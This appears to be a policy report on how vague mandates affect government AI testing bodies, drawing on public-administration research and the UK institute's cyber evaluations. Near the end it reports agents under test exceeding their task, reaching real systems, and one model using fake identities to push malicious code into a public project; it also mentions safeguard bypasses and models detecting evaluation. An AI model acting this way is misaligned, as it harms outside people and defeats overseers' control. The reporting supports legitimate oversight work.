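# Vague mandates in government AI institutes and their effect on frontier model testing

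## What a government AI body's mandate consists of, and how it can be vague

Since 2023, several governments have set up public bodies to test the most capable AI models. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and others followed. The survey *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts eleven jurisdictions with a safety institute or an equivalent. These bodies mostly study frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability at a given time. Their characteristic task is pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing what a model can do, and how well its safeguards hold, before the developer releases it.

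Government AI bodies differ in what they may demand of developers. The European Union's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under a statute, the EU AI Act, while the British and American testing bodies see unreleased models that developers voluntarily share. The bodies' names and tasks have also changed quickly. Britain's became the AI Security Institute ("the UK institute") fifteen months after it opened, and stopped covering some subjects. The American body ("the US center") is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025. Since autumn 2026 it has used the name on its current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

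Whether a vague mandate lets such bodies adapt or leaves them unable to act matters more as models improve. In November 2026 the UK institute told the prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If public testers cannot get access to a model, or cannot get anyone to act on what they find, the developer is still the only one judging its model.

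### Powers, remit and definitions

A mandate is what a government tells and allows a public body to do. It consists of powers, a remit and definitions, any of which can be vague.

Powers are what the body can legally compel others to do, such as hand over a model or delay a release. The US Food and Drug Administration has clear powers over medical devices that use AI. It can order recalls, require new labels and withdraw permission to sell, as Rost (2026) notes in a comparison of six ways of governing AI, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. The British government proposed a vague power in October 2026, in a clause for a cybersecurity bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms. On that description, a company could hardly tell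 beforehand what an inspector might ask for.

The remit is the set of subjects and tasks that a government assigns to the body, and the US center's has included both specific and vague items. NIST now lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks the center's evaluations will focus on, which is specific enough to settle whether a given test belongs. A few months earlier, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) included support for "the diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the U.S. economy" among the center's focus areas. That description is broad enough to fit almost any activity, arguably including a decision not to test.

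A mandate's definitions are the terms and thresholds that determine which models, developers and risks it covers. A January 2025 order by President Trump (Federal Register, 2025) took its definition of "artificial intelligence" from a numbered provision of the US Code. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, so the term came into official use before it was defined. In early December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that usage was still unsettled. The US center's task list now refers throughout to "SI systems". "Super intelligence" ordinarily means an intellect beyond human abilities, so a literal reader could conclude that the center has little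 or nothing to test, though presumably nobody at NIST intends that.

A definition can also be exact but useless to outsiders. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created the label "covered frontier model" for models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified process to decide which models qualify. Developers may ask whether their own model is covered, but the public has no way to check.

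Mandate ambiguity, then, is room for reasonable people to disagree about any of these parts.

### No powers, unclear powers and revocable powers

People who complain about weak mandates tend to conflate three problems that call for different remedies. A body may have no powers, powers of uncertain scope, or clear powers that a minister or president can revoke.

The UK institute unambiguously has no powers. Rost notes that it cannot compel disclosure, require changes to a model or block a release. This is not unusual. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* found no enforcement powers at any of the safety or evaluation institutes it recorded, which governments had set up "to measure and to advise". The UK institute needs permission to test models, and others control that permission. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the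 two companies would not let the institute test their new models. In October, the White House reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models, according to press reports cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). A more precisely worded remit would not have changed either event.

A government's powers over frontier models can also be unclear. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two strongest models without a licence. The company could not separate foreign from domestic users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 1 July. Legal commentators saw this as a first for export controls, according to a University of Surrey summary. Executive Order 14409, signed that June, includes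 a clause that its section on frontier models should not be read as authorising mandatory licensing, but the clause applies only to that section and does not limit export law. The law firm Ropes & Gray reflected the resulting doubt in the full title of its client note, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), which calls the order a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications".

Governments can revoke an AI body's powers or change its remit. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), set federal AI safety requirements that lasted until January 2025, when his successor cancelled them by executive order. In Britain, technology secretary Peter Kyle announced the UK institute's new name at a conference on 14 February 2025 and explained the change in a letter to a parliamentary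 committee ten days later. In the letter, Kyle (2025) removed bias and freedom of speech from the institute's remit and added a team on criminal misuse.

The usual way to make a mandate harder to revoke is to establish or empower the body by statute, so that a minister or president alone cannot abolish or redirect it. Statutory mandates can still be vague, however, and Kyle's letter, which had no statute behind it, was fairly precise about what the institute would and would not do.

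### What a frontier evaluation needs

In a pre-deployment evaluation, testers give a model tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, to see whether it has abilities that people could misuse. They also look for prompts that get past its safeguards and produce answers it should refuse to give. They then report their findings to the developer, and sometimes to ministers or the public.

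All of this depends on early access. Once a developer has released a model, a finding can only help people prepare for it, and if the release was open-weight, meaning anyone can download the model's files, nobody can recall it. Testers also need time, and Executive Order 14409 provides for access of up to 30 days before a developer shares a covered model with other trusted partners. Some useful work takes less time. The UK institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it in April 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

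Testers also need versions with reduced safeguards, because when a model refuses a dangerous request, they can't tell whether it could have carried the request out. These versions carry their own risks. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the UK institute made 122 test runs over four days in July 2026, using agents built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions. Some agents reached real systems outside the test, though the institute identified no resulting harm. A developer can therefore have genuine security reasons for limiting who gets access, and the depth of access varies between agreements.

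An institute also needs skilled staff and computing power, which legal powers do little to provide. Testers have to find weaknesses that the developer's own specialists missed. They must also repeat long tests many times, because a model that fails at nine attempts may succeed at the tenth. The UK institute has drawn strong technical people into government despite paying less than industry, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The Star puts the institute's public funding at £360 million, more than its American counterpart has.

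Finally, someone must be obliged to respond to the test results. In June 2026, a member of the House of Lords said that the UK institute had found ways around the safeguards of Mythos and a related model, Fable 5, before their launch, and that Anthropic had released Fable regardless (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The minister confirmed the tests and described the advice that government had since given to companies, but did not take up the peer's demand for a power to delay releases. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee raised the same gap in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), concluding that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company safety assessments differ.

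Evaluations can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and no mandate removes this limit, even for a well-equipped tester with firm powers. Rost also cites research in which models recognised with up to 80 percent accuracy that they were being evaluated.

### Two rival claims

Political scientists have long argued about loose mandates at older agencies. In the case of AI testing, the argument comes down to two claims.

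One argument for a vague mandate is that it allows adaptation. AI changes faster than legislation, so a body that a minister can direct to a new danger within days should do better than one that has to wait for an amended statute. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* similarly calls Britain's practice of leaving AI to existing regulators "adaptable and grounded in context", though it also lists the gaps. Defenders of the UK institute often add that developers are more open with testers who cannot punish them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, credits trust with the labs for a degree of access that no other independent body has had. This second point supports giving the body no enforcement powers, which a perfectly clear mandate could also do.

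If vague mandates help AI institutes adapt, we would expect their remits to change in response to technical evidence, and new kinds of tests to start soon after new risks appear. We would also expect developers to keep sharing models even after unflattering results, and institutes with loose mandates to reach new problems sooner than those working under detailed statutes.

The other claim is that vagueness prevents action. A body unsure of its authority avoids confrontation, and companies and ministers settle doubtful cases in their own favour. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, argued in July 2026 that the UK institute has world-class technical capacity but no connection to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). *Signals in the Noise* adds that the closeness to industry that secures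 access can also make a body less willing to enforce rules. A study of AI in policing, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), predicts that where nobody has the authority to say no, oversight becomes a performance that makes decisions already taken look legitimate.

If this view is right, institutes would be denied access when a developer or a foreign government has the most reason to refuse it. Serious findings would lead to no visible change, and remits would change with elections and reshuffles. Staff would lose time working out what they are allowed to do.

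Kyle's explanation for the UK institute's turn to security fits both claims. He cited a rise over eighteen months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. Such a rise would be a reason for the institute to adapt, but a minister would also cite it to justify a political choice. The tests the institute ran afterwards are better evidence than his explanation.

The effects of a small budget or a lack of powers can be mistaken for the effects of a vague mandate. If the UK institute outperforms the US center, its larger budget may explain more than its mandate does. A body without powers can lose access as easily with a clear mandate as with a vague one, so a developer's refusal to grant access proves little about vagueness. Showing that vagueness itself was the cause would require a case in which a body or a developer held back because it could not tell what the mandate allowed.

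### Yardsticks, and what they miss

The bodies can be compared on five measures: the number of models tested, the timing of tests relative to release, the findings published, the flaws that developers fixed, and the government decisions that changed.

The easiest way to measure testing is to count the models tested. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, put the UK institute's figure at over 30 in a written answer in April 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But a brief look at a minor update counts as much as a month spent on a new flagship model, and the figure leaves out how many models could have been tested. Narayan declined to offer a "running commentary" when asked in January whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had each given access to their latest models before release, according to Parallel Parliament.

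The timing of a test shows whether its findings could have affected a release, but not how many days the testers had or whether they tested the version that was released. Publication lets outsiders check the work, but a body that depends on developers' goodwill has a motive to favor less critical results when it chooses what to publish.

Of the results of testing, fixed flaws come closest to a direct safety benefit. Narayan wrote in March 2026, in another answer on Parallel Parliament, that the UK institute's testing had identified a large number of vulnerabilities, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri speak of dozens. Both refer to flaws found, not fixed. Often only the developer knows how well a fix worked and whether it carried over to the next model.

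Changed decisions are the hardest to attribute to an institute. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had the UK institute publish its letter briefing him on growing risks, and announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The briefing seems to have influenced him, but he had also just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a cyberattack apparently aided by AI had hit a government department the week before.

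The largest gap in all five measures is secret work. The US center leads only "unclassified evaluations", while the threshold for covered frontier models is classified. The UK institute works with defence scientists and the national security community. As governments steer testing towards security, less of it reaches the public, so a body may look inactive when it is doing the most work. Failures can also stay hidden. Rost notes that no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses the UK institute early access.

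## What research on other public agencies says about vague mandates

Government AI testers have existed for about three years, which is too short to settle whether vague mandates help or hurt them. Older agencies provide decades of evidence, but most of them regulate, spend money or deliver services, and few need a company's consent to do their work.

### Matland's ambiguity-conflict model

In *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature* (1995), the political scientist Richard Matland argued that the effect of vagueness depends on how much conflict there is over a policy. He defined ambiguity as uncertainty about a policy's goals or the means of reaching them. This is broader than mandate ambiguity because it includes cases where the necessary technology does not exist yet, which rewriting the mandate cannot fix. He defined conflict as a situation in which several organisations think a policy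 affects their interests and hold incompatible views of it. Combining high or low ambiguity with high or low conflict gives four types of implementation, and a different factor decides the outcome in each.

When goals are clear and nobody objects, the process is administrative implementation. A central authority knows what to do, and the outcome depends on whether it has the staff and money to do it. A later review, *Understanding the implementation of evidence-informed policies and practices from a policy perspective*, gives the eradication of smallpox as an example. In political implementation, the goals are clear but contested, as with public transit, and the outcome depends on power. Someone has to force or buy the cooperation of those who don't want to comply, although clear goals make it easy to see who is complying.

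Experimental implementation occurs when goals are vague but cause little conflict. The review's example is Head Start, an American programme for young children. The outcome depends on who takes part locally and what resources they have, so results vary from place to place and are hard to predict. Matland thought governments could learn a lot from such policies if they treated learning as the aim, but he also warned that local leaders could turn them into fiefdoms. Symbolic implementation occurs when goals are vague and people fight over them because they care about what the policy stands for, and the strongest local coalition decides the outcome.

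The claim that vagueness lets a body adapt roughly describes experimental implementation, and the claim that it prevents action describes symbolic implementation. Both could be true of one body at different times, because conflict can rise while the wording of the mandate stays the same. For example, an obscure office may improvise for years without opposition until its work starts to cost someone money.

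*A qualitative exploration of pharmacovigilance policy implementation in Jordan, Oman, and Kuwait* (Garashi, Steinke and Schafheutle, 2021) used the model to study how the three countries monitor medicines for side effects. All three had adopted the same regional guideline. Jordan had put it into law, Oman had issued its own guidelines, and Kuwait had sent drug companies a memo. In 56 interviews, people in Jordan and Oman mostly described the policy as clear. Kuwaiti officials did too, but many of the company employees who had to follow it did not. Each national centre had five full-time staff, so headcount does not explain the difference. Garashi and colleagues credited guidance from senior officials, training, and a plan with deadlines, all of which Oman managed without a law. These are impressions from three countries, and Kuwait's system was the youngest, but they suggest that an agency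 can misjudge how clear its own mandate is.

### Goal ambiguity in US federal agencies

Scholars had long asserted that vague goals hurt public agencies, but hardly anyone had measured the effect. When researchers asked managers how clear their organisations' goals were, government managers gave about the same ratings as business managers. Jung (2009) calls this result anomalous in a dissertation on the subject.

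Chun and Rainey (2005), in *Goal ambiguity in US Federal Agencies*, looked for more objective measures of goal ambiguity than managers' opinions. They defined it as the leeway that an organisation's goals leave for interpretation, and scored 115 federal agencies on four kinds of it. In a companion article, *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies* (2005), they compared such scores with employees' views of their agencies' managerial effectiveness, customer service, productivity and work quality, taken from a 2000 survey.

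| Kind of ambiguity | How Chun and Rainey measured it | Relation to the performance ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mission comprehension: what the mission means | A readability score, the Gunning-Fog Index, for the mission statement | Positive for managerial effectiveness and customer service |
| Directive: what actions the mission requires | Pages of rules the agency issues, divided by pages of legislation that apply to it | Negative for all four |
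| Evaluative: how to judge progress | Share of performance indicators that are subjective or count workload instead of results | Negative for all four |
| Priority: which goals come first | Number of long-term and annual goals | Negative for managerial effectiveness only |

Nine of the sixteen possible pairings were significantly negative and two were positive. The positive results are weak evidence that vagueness helps, because they rely on readability, which is a poor measure of leeway. The readability index penalises long sentences and long words, so "keep people safe" scores as clear even though it can be interpreted in many ways.

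A high score on the directive measure might reflect broad authority as much as a vague statute, because an earlier researcher devised the same ratio to gauge how much power an agency has. Nobody could calculate the ratio for a body with no statute, either. The evaluative measure is easier to apply to AI testing. For example, the number of models tested, which Britain's AI minister has cited for the UK institute, is a count of workload.

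Chun and Rainey controlled for many other variables, but their findings are correlational, so vagueness may not have caused the poor ratings. They had already found that ambiguity was related to competing demands and to the complexity of the policy problem, either of which could make an agency struggle even if its goals were clear. Failing agencies may also adopt vague goals to avoid being held accountable. Because employees supplied the ratings, the results may reflect frustration at work more than the service the public received. The size of the effects is also hard to interpret, since it is unclear how much a change in a page ratio matters for an agency's performance.

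Jung avoided relying on employees by using scores that the White House budget office gave to 767 federal programs. Programs with vaguer targets, vaguer deadlines and fewer goals tied to outcomes again did worse. But the office's questionnaire also asked whether a program had specific long-term measures, so vagueness lowered some scores almost by definition.

Surveys of state officials suggest that the effect of vague goals depends partly on political support. Moynihan (2005) found that clear goals and the support of elected officials were both associated with greater effectiveness in health and human services agencies. Stazyk and Goerdel (2011), in *The benefits of bureaucracy*, found that a firm internal hierarchy could offset vague goals and weak political support. They used data from the same survey project as Moynihan, so the two results are not fully independent. In Davis and Stazyk's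 *Developing and Testing a New Goal Taxonomy* (2015), employees were least sure of their roles when vague goals coincided with unsupportive politicians, and the pattern differed for other combinations. This is close to what Matland's model predicts. An agency with political support can probably function under a vague mandate, at least while its supporters remain in office.

### Why legislatures write vague laws

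Legislatures often leave laws vague on purpose. *A Comparative Theory of Legislation, Discretion, and the Policymaking Process*, a chapter of Huber and Shipan's book *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), treats statutory detail as a way of controlling agencies. Legislators have a reason to specify exactly what an agency must do if they expect it to disagree with them, and can leave more to its experts if they share its aims. Writing detailed law also takes time and expertise, which some legislatures lack. Legislators can be vaguer if they have other ways to control the agency, and a legislature whose two chambers disagree may be unable to settle on details.

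In another chapter, *The Design of Laws Across Separation of Powers Systems*, Huber and Shipan tested these ideas on every bill US states enacted over two years that affected recipients of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. They measured a law's detail by its length, which varied widely between states. Idaho, for instance, passed a very short and general law authorising an agency to set up managed care. Length is a crude measure, since a long law can still be unclear about the one point that matters. A rival explanation comes from Lavertu (2013), which reanalysed data that other scholars had used to link delegation to divided government and found that public attention to an issue was a far better predictor.

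Vagueness also helps a law pass. According to Jung's summary of the older literature, legislators who disagree can often support the same law only if each side can interpret its wording in its own way. Clearer goals would threaten the jurisdiction of more organisations and provoke more opposition.

Huber and Shipan wrote about legislatures, but their argument may also explain why ministers leave the remits of AI institutes loose. A minister who can redirect a body by letter has little need to specify its tasks in advance. This may shorten the body's life. Lee (2006), in a review of research on agency design, cites evidence that US agencies tend to last longer when their structure insulates them from politicians.

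### How agencies earn autonomy

Some agencies acquire more freedom than their legal mandates give them. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, examines the history of three US departments from 1862 to 1928. Carpenter calls an agency autonomous when politicians defer to its preferred course even though they would have chosen another. The Post Office and the Department of Agriculture gained this autonomy in some fields, but the Interior Department largely failed to.

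Carpenter attributes the difference to reputation. Officials who stayed in their posts for many years built skills that no rival had, and used them in small programmes that visibly worked. They also won allies across party and regional lines, until opposing the agency became politically risky. The Post Office, for example, began delivering mail to farms as an experiment in the 1890s. The service became so popular that it strengthened the department's position when it sought to carry parcels as well.

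Carpenter's later book *Reputation and Power* (2010) covers the Food and Drug Administration. A 1938 law required companies to show that new drugs were safe, and he found that officials were already considering whether drugs worked before Congress required proof of it in 1962. Before the 1962 law passed, the agency had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. The episode built the agency's public reputation and helped the law pass.

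An AI institute could build a reputation in a similar way, by finding serious flaws that developers had missed. But the Food and Drug Administration already had the power to keep a drug off the market when it made its reputation. A testing institute without such power may earn respect and still be unable to make a company delay a release. Reputation also takes a long time to build, and the officials in Carpenter's successful cases had decades.

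### The Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has worked with vague statutory powers since 1914, when Congress created it to stop "unfair methods of competition". Congress deliberately left the phrase undefined because businesses would invent new tricks faster than legislators could list them. In 1931 the Supreme Court overturned an FTC order against misleading advertising for a weight-loss remedy because the commission had not shown harm to competitors. Congress responded in 1938 by banning "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which let the FTC protect consumers directly.

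The commission took a broader view of what counted as unfair, and in 1978 it proposed restrictions on television advertising to children. Advertisers and manufacturers lobbied hard against the plan. Congress briefly let the agency's funding lapse in 1980 and barred it from basing such a rule on unfairness. The FTC then adopted a narrower test, and Congress wrote a version of it into law in 1994. Under that law, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury.

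This test isn't tied to a particular technology, so the FTC could apply it to the internet without a new statute. In the late 1990s the commission began to pursue companies for deception when they broke their own privacy promises. By the mid-2000s it was also treating poor data security as unfair, whether or not a company had promised anything. After hackers stole the payment details of more than 600,000 customers of the hotel group Wyndham, the company objected that it had no fair notice of the security the law required. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2015, finding that the statutory test gave the company enough warning. In 2023 the FTC applied the test to facial recognition, alleging that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The settlement barred the company from using the technology for surveillance for five years.

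Judges were less willing to accept vague remedies. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring the medical laboratory LabMD to maintain a "reasonable" security programme, because neither the company nor a court could tell what would satisfy it. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a provision the FTC had long used to recover money for consumers did not allow it to do so.

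This history supports the case for adaptability, but throughout it the FTC had powers to investigate companies and take them to court. Vague wording extended the reach of those powers. When the commission went further than Congress would tolerate, legislators narrowed its mandate by statute but left most of it intact.

### Ambiguous powers after Loper Bright

For forty years, American agencies had another reason to welcome unclear statutes. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a court first asked whether Congress had settled the question in dispute. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency in charge, even if the judges would have read it differently. The agency could therefore usually choose the meaning it preferred and change its mind later.

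The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Herring fishing companies had challenged a rule that made them pay for observers on their boats, although the fisheries statute did not clearly authorise the charge. The majority held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how courts review agencies, requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. They may learn from an agency's expertise but need not defer to it. The Court left in place earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron*. It also accepted that Congress can expressly give an agency discretion, for example to define a term. Judges then check that the agency has stayed within that discretion and reasoned properly.

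An ambiguous power is now less useful to an agency, because the agency must persuade a judge that its reading is the best one. A company has more reason to sue when an agency uses an old statute in a new way. Lawyers can still argue that a word like "unfair" itself grants discretion, and the 1994 test gives the FTC stronger legal support than the word alone.

Much of this does not apply to the US center, which has no statute to interpret. Developers can decline its requests without going to court. The center's authority depends on the Commerce Department's instructions and the developers' consent, and *Loper Bright* affects neither. The ruling would start to matter if Congress gave the center power to compel access. Legislators would then be wise to state expressly who decides which models the law covers, instead of leaving a gap for the center to fill.

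The ruling also does not clearly limit the export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic's models in June 2026. The Court based its decision on the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress has exempted export-control decisions from those provisions.

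## The UK AI Security Institute

### From taskforce to institute

The UK institute's remit arguably changed more in its first seven months than in the three years since. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. Part of its job was promotion, because ministers wanted Britain to build and use large general-purpose models as well as make them safe. By September the body had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, was mainly recruiting researchers to assess what the most capable models could do. In November, when Sunak hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, his government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. It was the first government-backed AI safety body in the world, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety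 Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper, left the promotional work with the science department. The institute's job was to test advanced models, do basic research on safety, and share information with other governments, companies and academics. The tests were to cover abilities with both peaceful and harmful uses, effects on society, the security of AI systems, and the possible loss of human control over them. Parliament passed no law at any stage, and the government stated that the institute was not a regulator. It was therefore clear from the start that the institute had no regulatory powers, but its remit was broad enough to include almost any serious risk from AI.

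### What the 2025 renaming changed

On 24 February 2025, Peter Kyle, whose Labour government had taken office in 2024, gave Parliament two accounts of the institute's new name that differ on whether its work was changing. His letter (Kyle, 2025) took bias and freedom of speech out of the remit, which reads like a reduction in the institute's work. In his written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", which suggests that only the name was changing.

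The founding paper doesn't support the second account, because it listed biased outputs and discrimination among the effects on society that the institute would examine. Kyle may still have been right about how staff spent their time, since the institute's early publications were mostly about hacking, weapons and safeguards. He also named other government programmes that would deal with bias, including a competition to find technical ways of reducing it.

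Both documents covered danger that could come from the models themselves, as well as from people who misuse them. Kyle also gave the institute new work. He created the criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He added in the statement that American companies had led in taking security risks seriously, but that Britain needed to scrutinise everyone's models.

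The institute's later publications show that it followed this instruction. It compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models and found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. It reported that the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. These estimates help a government judge how long it has to prepare once a dangerous ability appears in a closed model. The institute also needed no developer's permission to test the open-weight models.

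But it also continued research that few people would call security. In December 2025 *Science* published the institute's study of how chatbots change people's political opinions, which had nearly 77,000 participants and covered 19 models and about 700 issues. Some of its researchers also work on alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as its developers and users intend. Alignment was a central subject of AI safety long before the institute changed its name. Apart from the work on bias, the institute's work therefore changed less than its new name suggested.

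Kyle presented the renaming to Parliament as a clarification, while critics saw a narrower remit. The OECD entry, which an analyst updated in July 2026, records a broader mandate covering both safety and security, but dates the change a month too early. The remit is ambiguous in the sense used here because the OECD entry and the responsible minister's account differ on whether it grew. There is little sign, though, that the disagreement stopped anyone at the institute from working.

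The Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the explicit removal of bias from the AI Security Institute's remit, because bias affects people who are already subject to automated decisions. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, was more concerned about the AI Security Institute's new closeness to defence. She welcomed the prospect of research into the security weaknesses of frontier models, but warned that piecemeal or superficial checks could lead to military systems being declared safe before they were ready. She wanted evaluations insulated from industry partnerships.

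The tests described below are hard to call superficial, but Khlaaf's point about independence has more support. The institute has since expanded its collaboration with Google DeepMind under a new research agreement, which gives it more to lose by publishing an unwelcome result.

### Legal position, money and staff

The institute is a directorate, or internal division, of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to its website. It has no legal existence apart from the government, so a minister can merge it, move it or change what it works on without asking Parliament.

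It is less clear which department the institute now belongs to. The government reorganised its departments in 2026, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, works from both the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. On 30 November, the web page for the two institute directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still listed the institute under the old science department. The page may just be out of date. The uncertainty would matter more if ministers disagreed about the institute's priorities, because an internal division takes its instructions from whoever runs the department.

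The institute's funding has grown from the taskforce's original £100 million to £360 million, according to The Star. It had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024. Narayan (2026) put the number of technical experts at "over a hundred" in an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. The institute therefore kept growing after it was renamed, although a headcount can't show whether researchers in particular subjects left.

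### Cyber evaluations

The institute's best-documented work is on hacking. In May 2026 it published an estimate of how fast models were improving, based on the length of the cyber tasks they could reliably complete. A task's length is roughly the time a skilled person would need to complete it, which serves as a measure of difficulty. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told the Commons in September that this length had doubled every five months since late 2024 and that the newest models were substantially ahead of that trend. Doubling every five months is slightly more than a fivefold increase each year.

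A trend like this helps ministers plan, but it depends on which tasks the testers chose. A model may do well at separate exercises and still fail to combine those skills into an attack. The institute therefore also builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into from start to finish.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, made by Anthropic, became the first model to complete a range named The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber security. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in for the model to find, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

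Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security company SpecterOps. Two OpenAI models beat it the first time the institute tested them. The figures in the table come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| OpenAI model | Successful runs on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
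| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

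The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company. The lack of a security team probably matters most, since companies rely heavily on noticing intruders to protect themselves. If each model had the same head start, the setup error matters less for comparing them, and going from no successes to a perfect record within a few model releases is a large change.

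The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, and published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. By then OpenAI had rated the model "Critical", its highest category of cyber risk, and the institute's results supported that rating. Independent checks are especially valuable when a developer has a commercial reason to rate its model as less dangerous. Here the institute and OpenAI agreed, so the case doesn't show what would have happened if the institute had found a risk that OpenAI denied.

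After Mythos Preview finished one of the institute's test ranges in April, the institute had a much harder one ready by the autumn, without waiting for new instructions from a minister. That was quick for a government body but too slow to keep ahead of the models. The new range took months of engineering, which a different mandate would not have shortened.

### Flaws in developers' safeguards

The evidence on the institute's safeguard testing is patchier. Cavanaugh and Camilleri take their count of dozens of vulnerabilities from the annual report of the institute's parent department, which has an interest in showing results.

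Developers have supplied some better evidence. They sometimes credit the institute in system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models, and two companies gave fuller accounts in September 2025. OpenAI wrote that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering fixes. Anthropic wrote that British and American government testers had found a flaw that led it to redesign part of its safeguards instead of patching the one problem. These are the clearest cases of the institute's work making a product safer. But each company chose what to disclose, so the accounts reveal little about any findings that it disputed or did not fix.

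### The institute's own security incident

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. AI agents under test had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published its *Incident Report* a week later.

All 122 runs used the same cybersecurity challenge, and in 10 of them an agent went beyond its task. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that investigators traced 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. One agent left public messages that other agents later found and used.

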